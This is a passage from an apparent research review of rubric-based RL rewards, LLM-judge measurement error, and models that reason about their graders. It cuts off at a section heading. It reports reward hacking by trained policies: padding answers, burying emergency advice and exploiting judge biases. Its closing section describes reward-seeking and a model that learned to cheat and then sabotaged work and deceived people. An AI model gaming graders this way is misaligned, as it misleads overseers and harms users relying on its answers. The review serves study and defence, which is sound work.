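Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two thirds of the largest gain. Rubrics added about 4 points more. Model-written rubrics worked as well as human-written ones if the model had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

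In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so its biases may have inflated the HealthBench gain. The GPQA gain is more reliable evidence because those answers are either right or wrong.

### Trading a vital criterion for minor ones

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious omission by meeting minor criteria. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of four minor criteria, such as listing possible causes and suggesting questions for a doctor. A response that meets all four minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 8, while one that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 5.

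| Response | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four minor criteria but omits the ambulance | 8 of 13 | 0.62 |
| Says only to call an ambulance | 5 of 13 | 0.38 |

If these were the only two responses in a GRPO group, the first would get an advantage of +1 and the second −1, so training would make the dangerous answer more likely.

A response that met every criterion would still score highest, so the policy can learn the right behaviour even when the scores are summed. But it may rarely recognise an emergency, while it can add a list of causes to any answer, so meeting the minor criteria is a quicker way to raise the reward. Two later studies examined how this kind of reward affects medical advice. One focused on the judge and the contents of the rubric, and the other on summing the scores.

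### Training against a weak or a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against two judges. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, also used in the 2025 experiments, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the responses but was not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

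Every 25 training steps, the team scored the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. It then measured what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check were rejected by all three panel members.

| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
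| Strong judge | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent learning was not real. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not confined to a small model. These rates are far above the judge's error rate on ordinary responses, which was about 10% for wrongly credited medical criteria. But judge errors are naturally concentrated among verdicts that have just changed, and their share of those verdicts would rise if real learning slowed while random errors continued. The HealthBench results are therefore an important second check. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while with the strong judge it ended at 31.6%.

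The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, with help from GPT-5.4, into three types of error:

- The judge gave credit for part of a requirement (36%). If a criterion asks for both a diagnosis and a follow-up test, naming only the diagnosis might be enough.
- The judge treated something the response only implied, or left out, as if it were there (35%).
- The judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim (29%).

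The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, with the types of error in nearly the same proportions. A better judge of this kind seems to make the same types of mistakes less often, so a policy can still find mistakes to exploit.

Running the panel of three frontier judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They showed the policy a rubric, had it write ten responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was hidden. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy now does without the rubric what it could previously do only with it. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak judge's score kept rising, so it could not be used this way. When the untrained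 medical model could read the rubric, it scored 0.75 out of 1 with the panel, higher than any trained policy scored without the rubric.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the untrained model and the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On 7-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

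The team's explanation is that rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in its sample, while only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that penalised unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a criterion that asks for advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might be bloated or subtly false.

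This evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting. The judges without a rubric were also told to score a short, accurate response above one that listed many items and got several wrong. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the rubrics encouraged, so it could have influenced the result.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal using two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the detailed rubric for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on other medical rubrics using the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Published work usually reports only a coverage score, which would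 have shown an improvement.

The trained policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required not burying the referral in a long text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative writing. A weakness of using judges without rubrics as the standard is that they can disagree widely. In science, one such judge preferred the untrained model's answers in about 1% of comparisons and another in 90%.

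### Missing criteria or added points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the scores for separate criteria. To see which changes the total rewards, the researchers edited the model's pre-training-run answers to 300 medical prompts and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test made almost no difference, because no criterion penalized it.

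They then trained policies on the same criteria combined in other ways. One method sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a medical consultation, and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. In the chest pain example, suppose the ambulance and two minor criteria form one group, worth 9 points, and the other two criteria form a second, worth 4. The response that omits the ambulance now scores 4/13 instead of 8/13. The rule is also harsh on a response that says only to call an ambulance, which now scores zero because it misses the two minor criteria in that group.

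The full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which specifies something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

| Policy | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
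| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria were combined helped, even though their wording stayed the same. Making answers 42% shorter hardly helped, so length itself was not the main problem. These results are stronger evidence about cause than the correlations from Mahmoud and colleagues, because the researchers changed one thing and averaged three runs of each version.

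Adding up scores can't be the whole explanation, though. ProRubric recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. The researchers point out that it still adds up scores across groups, so a policy can still gain by writing more. But when they put all the criteria into a single group, which leaves nothing to add up, appropriateness was still only 36.9. The explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues fits the rest of the loss better. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Combining the listed criteria differently does little about faults that no criterion mentions. Failure clauses are meant to cover some of those faults, but removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points.

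The simplest alternative to summing the criterion scores is to have the judge read the whole list and give one score, the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues in 2025. It did as well as ProRubric except in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. It also makes the rubric less transparent, because nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

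Ordinary fine-tuning on responses supplied with the medical rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model, with slightly better HealthBench coverage than ProRubric, so a small model can improve on both measures at once. But fine-tuning lowered scores on other tests, including a drop of 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

### Planting a bias in the judge

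In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a judge's biases a policy will exploit, or when. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment where both are known. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and this score stands in for true quality. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, and the software adds 0.5 to the reward if that judge finds it. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself.

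The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two kinds of task, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. To date its onset, the team tracked the gap between the full reward and the first judge's score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. The onset was the step where both had passed their thresholds. The team repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common step.

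The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
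| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers. Training on real quality then makes the feature more common, and the policy starts to receive the bonus. A feature that usually accompanies bad answers has to overcome that disadvantage first. In the two runs without hacking, the features were rare for the task, and longer training might still have led to hacking. A short trial run can therefore look safe even when a bias would surface after 500 steps.

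Once hacking began, how fast it spread depended on whether the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time, and the fixed format spread most slowly.

The hacking lowered performance on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the self-praise run ended at 36.1, below the untrained model. The planted biases are a simplification, since each run had one clear bias with a fixed bonus, while a real judge has many overlapping biases. The step numbers would not carry over to ordinary training, but researchers could test whether the ordering does.

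Wang and colleagues also used the known onsets to test detectors. The best was a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is and searches the training log for where it began. It has access to the rubrics and total scores but not the planted bonus. Its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases, because self-praise or a set phrase looks unremarkable until one sees it spread over many steps.

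### Finding a rubric's gaps before training

Language models write most training rubrics, and the models' mistakes become part of the reward. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no prevention trials, so the honest answer is that no probability can be given. A Claude model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. A response written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

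Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. An attacking model then read each rubric and wrote a response to suit it. The attack succeeded if the response scored at least as high as the honest answer and another model found that the response broke the rules on what the evidence supports. The success rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. The absolute rates are unreliable, because on 45 harder questions, changing only the set-up that checked for broken rules moved one model's rate from 33% to 76%.

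The same kind of attack can improve a rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use it in a loop:

1. A model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. If a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the response might also place Paris in Asia.
2. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and important.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch it.
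4. The revision stands if the faulty response now loses points and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds per prompt. The finished rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Policies trained on them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Unlike regrouping an existing list, the loop can add missing criteria, but it is limited to faults that the attacking model finds.

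### Changing the reward during training

Another approach tries to keep the policy from relying on any one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. A policy that begins every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" then earns the point only on steps that include that criterion. On average, training still pushes the policy in the same direction as the full rubric would. The omissions mainly add noise, most of all for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

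The team trained against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. In medicine, the gold judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained without dropping any rubric criteria peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, a familiar pattern of overoptimisation. Dropping criteria during training hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with all criteria kept and 16.4 points with half of them dropped.

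Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria test the same thing and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the gold score in both subjects at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group, which concentrates optimization pressure instead of spreading it, did worse than standard training. Late in training, the medical score was 27.0 with this reweighting, 28.2 with the standard reward and 30.1 with dropout.

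Rubrics can also change along with the policy. A criterion that every response meets, or that none does, doesn't help GRPO distinguish between responses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, have the policy write some responses with the rubric in view and some without. A model then tightens criteria that all of these responses meet and relaxes those that none meet. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 61.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for fixed rubrics and 59.5 for Online Rubrics, an earlier method that adds criteria during training.

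These remedies have faced different tests, so their gains can't be ranked by size.

| Remedy | Independent measure | Standard training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Change in overall medical quality, 7-point scale, judged without a rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Grouped criteria (ProRubric) | Appropriateness (54.1 before training) | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Dropout of half the criteria | Gold score in science late in training (peak 67.5 without dropout, 69.8 with it) | 50.4 | 57.4 |
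| Rubrics that change | None | – | – |

The evidence that the method itself caused the gain is strongest for grouping, which was tested with three runs per version and controls for length and weights, although one overall score did equally well in medicine. Results from the panel, HealthBench and judges without a rubric support using stronger judges, but each comes from a single run, and a better judge costs more at every training step. Dropout costs almost nothing and helped at three model sizes, with one run per setting. Most of the benchmarks used to test changing rubrics also score answers against rubrics, so a policy that had learned to satisfy criteria without answering better could also have done well on them. Zhang and colleagues' method also trains the policy to imitate what it writes when shown the rubric, so the gain may not come from the changes to the criteria.

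## How far LLM judges can be trusted as measurements, 2025 to 2026

Much of the evidence on rubric-based training comes from LLM judges, which make errors. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured those errors, worked out how far statistical methods can correct them, and asked whether agreement with people is the right test of a judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

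kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. Suppose a judge and a person each approve 82% of answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both approve 67% of answers and both reject 3%, so they would agree on 70%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.5.

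### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench records human preferences, while each pair in JudgeBench has one objectively correct answer.

| | Pairs | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Average gap between agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.376 | 0.511 | 39 points |
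| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.271 | 0.875 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.616 | 0.898 | 10 points |

A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven judges moved by at least four places, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, since the average gap in kappa between neighbouring judges on MT-Bench is 0.007, roughly half the sampling error of each kappa. But the differences on JudgeBench are large, so a judge that matches people's tastes can still be poor at spotting a wrong answer.

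Norman and colleagues report position bias ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They define it as how far the first response's share of wins is from 50% when every pair is shown in both orders. By that definition, Qwen would favour one position 69% of the time. That conflicts with their finding that swapping the order changed only 19% of Qwen's verdicts, which would limit the bias to about 0.095 if there were no ties. The published figure may instead be the gap between the two positions' shares of wins, which would be about 60% and 40% for Qwen.

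Qwen also had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, meaning it gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again. Repeatability does not show that verdicts are accurate, because a judge that always picked the first response would also be perfectly repeatable.

KR-20, a measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the people taking it, can also mislead about LLM judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 depends mostly on the set of answers, so a high value is no evidence of a good judge.

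Verbosity bias, measured as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that three of them favored longer answers. It used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three had correlations below 0.003 in the larger study. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, which can hide a bias that appears when one answer is a padded copy of the other.

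### Ties and the headline gap

Norman and colleagues report that, on MT-Bench, every judge's agreement exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 points. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their numbers don't support this. They put chance agreement at about one third and say that 85% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, although the formula for kappa gives 0.78.

Ties are the likely explanation. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and kappa appears to keep them.

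| | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out of both | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Ties kept in both | 65% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Ties left out of agreement, chance set at one third | 85% | 33% | 0.78 |

The second row matches the published kappa, and 65% is close to the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people when ties were included. Soumik counted a tie as a third verdict when calculating both agreement and kappa. He reports 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.549 for the best set-up, a gap of only 16 points. The other two benchmarks have no tied labels. With chance agreement of 50%, their average gaps should be about 21 and 9 points, close to the reported 24 and 10.

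On MT-Bench, then, about half of the gap comes from comparing agreement on clear cases with kappa on all cases.

### From verdicts to a model's accuracy

Evaluations often use LLM judges to estimate what share of a model's answers are right. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how often the judge recognises right answers (its sensitivity) and wrong ones (its specificity). In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged each other's feedback on 366 faulty school Python programs. They recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback.

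Suppose a judge approves 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of incorrect ones, and a model is right 60% of the time. The judge correctly approves 0.60 × 0.96 = 57.6% of all answers and wrongly approves 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%, so the model appears to be 87.6% correct. A model that is right 80% of the time would appear to be 91.8% correct, so a real difference of 20 points would appear as about 4.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

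true accuracy = (apparent accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60. The formula requires both error rates, and estimating them takes answers that people have also marked. The small denominator magnifies any mistake in the rates. If the judge's specificity is really 30% but the developer uses 25%, a model that is right 65% of the time gets a corrected score of 57%.

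It is risky to estimate a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. If a model that is right 65% of the time makes mistakes that are slightly easier for the judge to spot, it can seem worse than a model that is right 60% of the time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and warns that the wrong result can come with high apparent confidence.

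### How many human labels a judge can save

Lee and colleagues give an example in which a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity approves 30% of answers, and about 200 human labels produce a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually easy because that approval rate corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, so the interval can only extend upwards.

Developers could also skip the judge and have people mark a random sample of the model's answers. A third option, prediction-powered inference, uses people's marks on a random sample to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts this from the judge's score on a much larger set. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that the best version of this method needs the fewest human marks of any unbiased method that uses such random samples. Compared with using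 people's marks alone, it reduces the number needed by a fraction no larger than the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones.

The table shows how many human labels it takes to measure a model's accuracy to within 5 points when the model is right 60% of the time. The figures come from the formulas in both papers and assume unlimited judge verdicts. For the correction, they also assume equal numbers of labelled right and wrong answers.

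| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Labels with the 1978 correction | Fewest labels possible |
|---|---|---|
| 96% and 25% | 3,050 | 330 |
| 90% and 70% | 560 | 230 |
| 90% and 90% | 220 | 140 |
| No judge | 370 | 370 |

With the first judge, the correction needs eight times as many labels as using no judge at all, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not using the share of labelled answers that were right. But it still works when the labelled answers come from an older or harder set with a different share of right answers, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference would be biased in that case.

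The main theorem from Dorner and colleagues is that if a judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge recognises 90% of both right and wrong answers. The judge rejects 18% of the answers, and half of those rejections are mistakes. An unbiased method can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 39%.

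A weak judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so the more accurate model gets the lower score. Even a judge that is right 85% of the time can overstate one model's accuracy by 15 points and understate another's by 15.

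In experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, LLM judges rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so mainly when leading models judged much weaker ones. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes. With their correction, none would have been more precise than using the same human labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than the human labels alone.

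Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. A developer testing a new model that may be better than every available judge cannot assume either condition holds.

### When the responses stay the same

A score can also depend on how the judge is set up, including the grading scale. *ELITR-Bench* (2024), a test on meeting transcripts, had GPT-4 grade answers out of 10. Compared with human scores, the grades fell into only three distinct groups, 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026). A rise from 6 to 8 on such a scale may therefore not indicate a better answer, so the 2026 project used a scale of 0, 1 and 2. Zheng and colleagues had also warned that single grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

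The prompt also affects a judge's verdicts. In Soumik's tests, requiring Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step before its verdict raised its agreement with people by 7.3 points. Repeating one prompt many times measures only the randomness in the judge's output, not its sensitivity to the prompt. Zhu recommends testing several wordings of the instructions instead.

Newer judges aren't always better. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench, from 0.451 to 0.457. GPT-5.4-mini did worse than the older GPT-4.1-mini on both, scoring 0.372 against 0.466 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-mini's built-in reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Providers can also update a model without announcing it. A fair comparison between this year's model and last year's therefore requires judging both sets of answers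 again with the same judge.

### Which corrections help

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias across five judges. In the most successful, the judge reasoned and scored five criteria, repeated this with the answers in the opposite order, and the result was a tie if the two verdicts differed. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B gained 4.5 points, but this could be chance, given how many comparisons the study made. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear gain. Some of the improvement may come from declaring more ties, since people also called many of these pairs ties.

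The largest bias in the study was a preference for formatted text. Given the same content with and without headings and lists, four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose it 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't help, because the formatting moves with the answer. Removing the formatting before judging would help, but it would also hide formatting that makes an answer easier to read.

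Another common remedy is a panel of judges. If 17 judges were each right 65% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong 10% of the time. But LLM judges share training data and preferences, so they often make the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. The panel of 17 was wrong on 34% of Chatbot Arena pairs, although some of those errors may reflect the taste of the one visitor who voted on the pair.

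Ba and colleagues looked for unreliable verdicts without human labels by combining three warning signs: uncertainty in the panel, judges whose confidence didn't fit the rest of the panel, and verdicts that changed with the prompt or answer order. The error rate was 20% on the half of the Chatbot Arena pairs with the fewest warning signs. The other half could go to human reviewers. But the method can still miss a mistake that every judge makes confidently.

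Majority voting works especially badly when judges approve too many wrong answers. If 14 independent judges each catch a wrong answer 25% of the time, a majority of at least eight will catch it only 1% of the time. Rejecting an answer when at least four judges object catches 48% of wrong answers, and if each judge wrongly rejects 4% of right answers, this rule wrongly rejects only 0.2%. In AICET's experiment, majority voting reduced the worst error in a model's estimated accuracy from 17.6 to 14.8 points, while the four-vote rule reduced it to 2.8. Estimating each judge's error rates from people's marks on five models' feedback reduced the worst error to 1.2 points, but took about 200 hours of human work. The best number of votes depends on the judges' errors, so it may not be four for another task.

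### What the human labels measure

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Agreement with people shows that a judge is valid, or measures what it is supposed to, only if the labels are valid too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested simple predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. These reproduced 67.4% of human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would get 50%, and 62.4% of the labels on RewardBench. RewardBench's designers had limited the length of the chosen responses, which made the shorter response the right choice in about 60% of pairs.

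The MT-Bench result may have occurred because better answers really are longer and more neatly laid out, or because appearance swayed voters. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested validity more directly by editing scientific claims. A valid judge's verdict should change when an edit makes a claim go beyond its evidence, but not when the edit changes only the wording. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, such as by removing "may". Three people independently decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported.

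Seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits, so they would have scored very well on consistency tests alone, but they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made a claim more certain. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% overall.

The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges might do better. The edits were also subtle, and the researchers set each judge's threshold for changing its verdict so that the verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. This reduces the number of real changes a judge can detect. The result is a reason for caution about one kind of judgement, and it doesn't give an error rate for judges in general.

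### The case for judges

The strongest evidence for LLM judges comes from questions with known answers. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right answer from a pair 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. Swapping the order of the answers changed only about 2% of the two leaders' verdicts, even though Norman and colleagues had limited or switched off extended reasoning. The 2024 finding that strong judges struggle with such pairs no longer holds for the best models. However, GPT-4o wrote the answers in this test, and newer models can solve many of the questions themselves. The test therefore shows that a strong judge can mark a weaker model's work, which is also the case in which Dorner and colleagues allow for large savings.

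Defenders also argue that LLM judges should be compared with people. In the original MT-Bench study, two people judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time with ties included, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. A judge's kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is therefore similar to human agreement, and about half of the 21 judges reached at least 0.45. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different sets of votes, and because a judge that tends to side with the majority has an advantage over a single person.

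This defence is reasonable for questions of taste, where people legitimately differ and no judge could agree perfectly with everyone. It is weaker for questions of fact, because two people and a judge can all agree while missing the same error.

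## Models that learn what the grader wants, 2025 to 2026

A policy can exploit the errors of an LLM judge or a rubric without representing the grader. From 2025, researchers also studied models that reason about what their grader will reward and act on it. Such a model could behave well in every test and differently elsewhere, so good test results would be much less reassuring.

### A behaviour and a disposition

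Reward-seeking is a disposition to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards, which makes it different from reward hacking, a behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can have either without the other. For example, a coding model may have learned to mark every difficult test to be skipped. This is reward hacking, but it can be a narrow habit that involves no reasoning about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker that believes its grader rewards honesty will answer honestly and not hack, at least until that belief changes.

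In one evaluation, the researchers asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

Several frontier models have produced reasoning of this kind during training, but it is a poor measure of reward-seeking. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does.

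### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's team first supplied a pretrained model with hints on gaming its rewards. Its training then continued in real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors, deceive people and sabotage work, although the training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviours.

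Strictly warning the model during training not to hack the reward made it more likely to sabotage and lie. Telling it that the shortcut was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, though the model still exploited the flawed reward. Anthropic's explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission is still doing as it was told.

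The hints made hacking more likely, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports narrower effects in four training games with deliberate loopholes, such as a score field that the model could edit. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, but the exploits carried over to other tasks only in limited ways. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned by imitating another model.

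### Two copies with opposite beliefs

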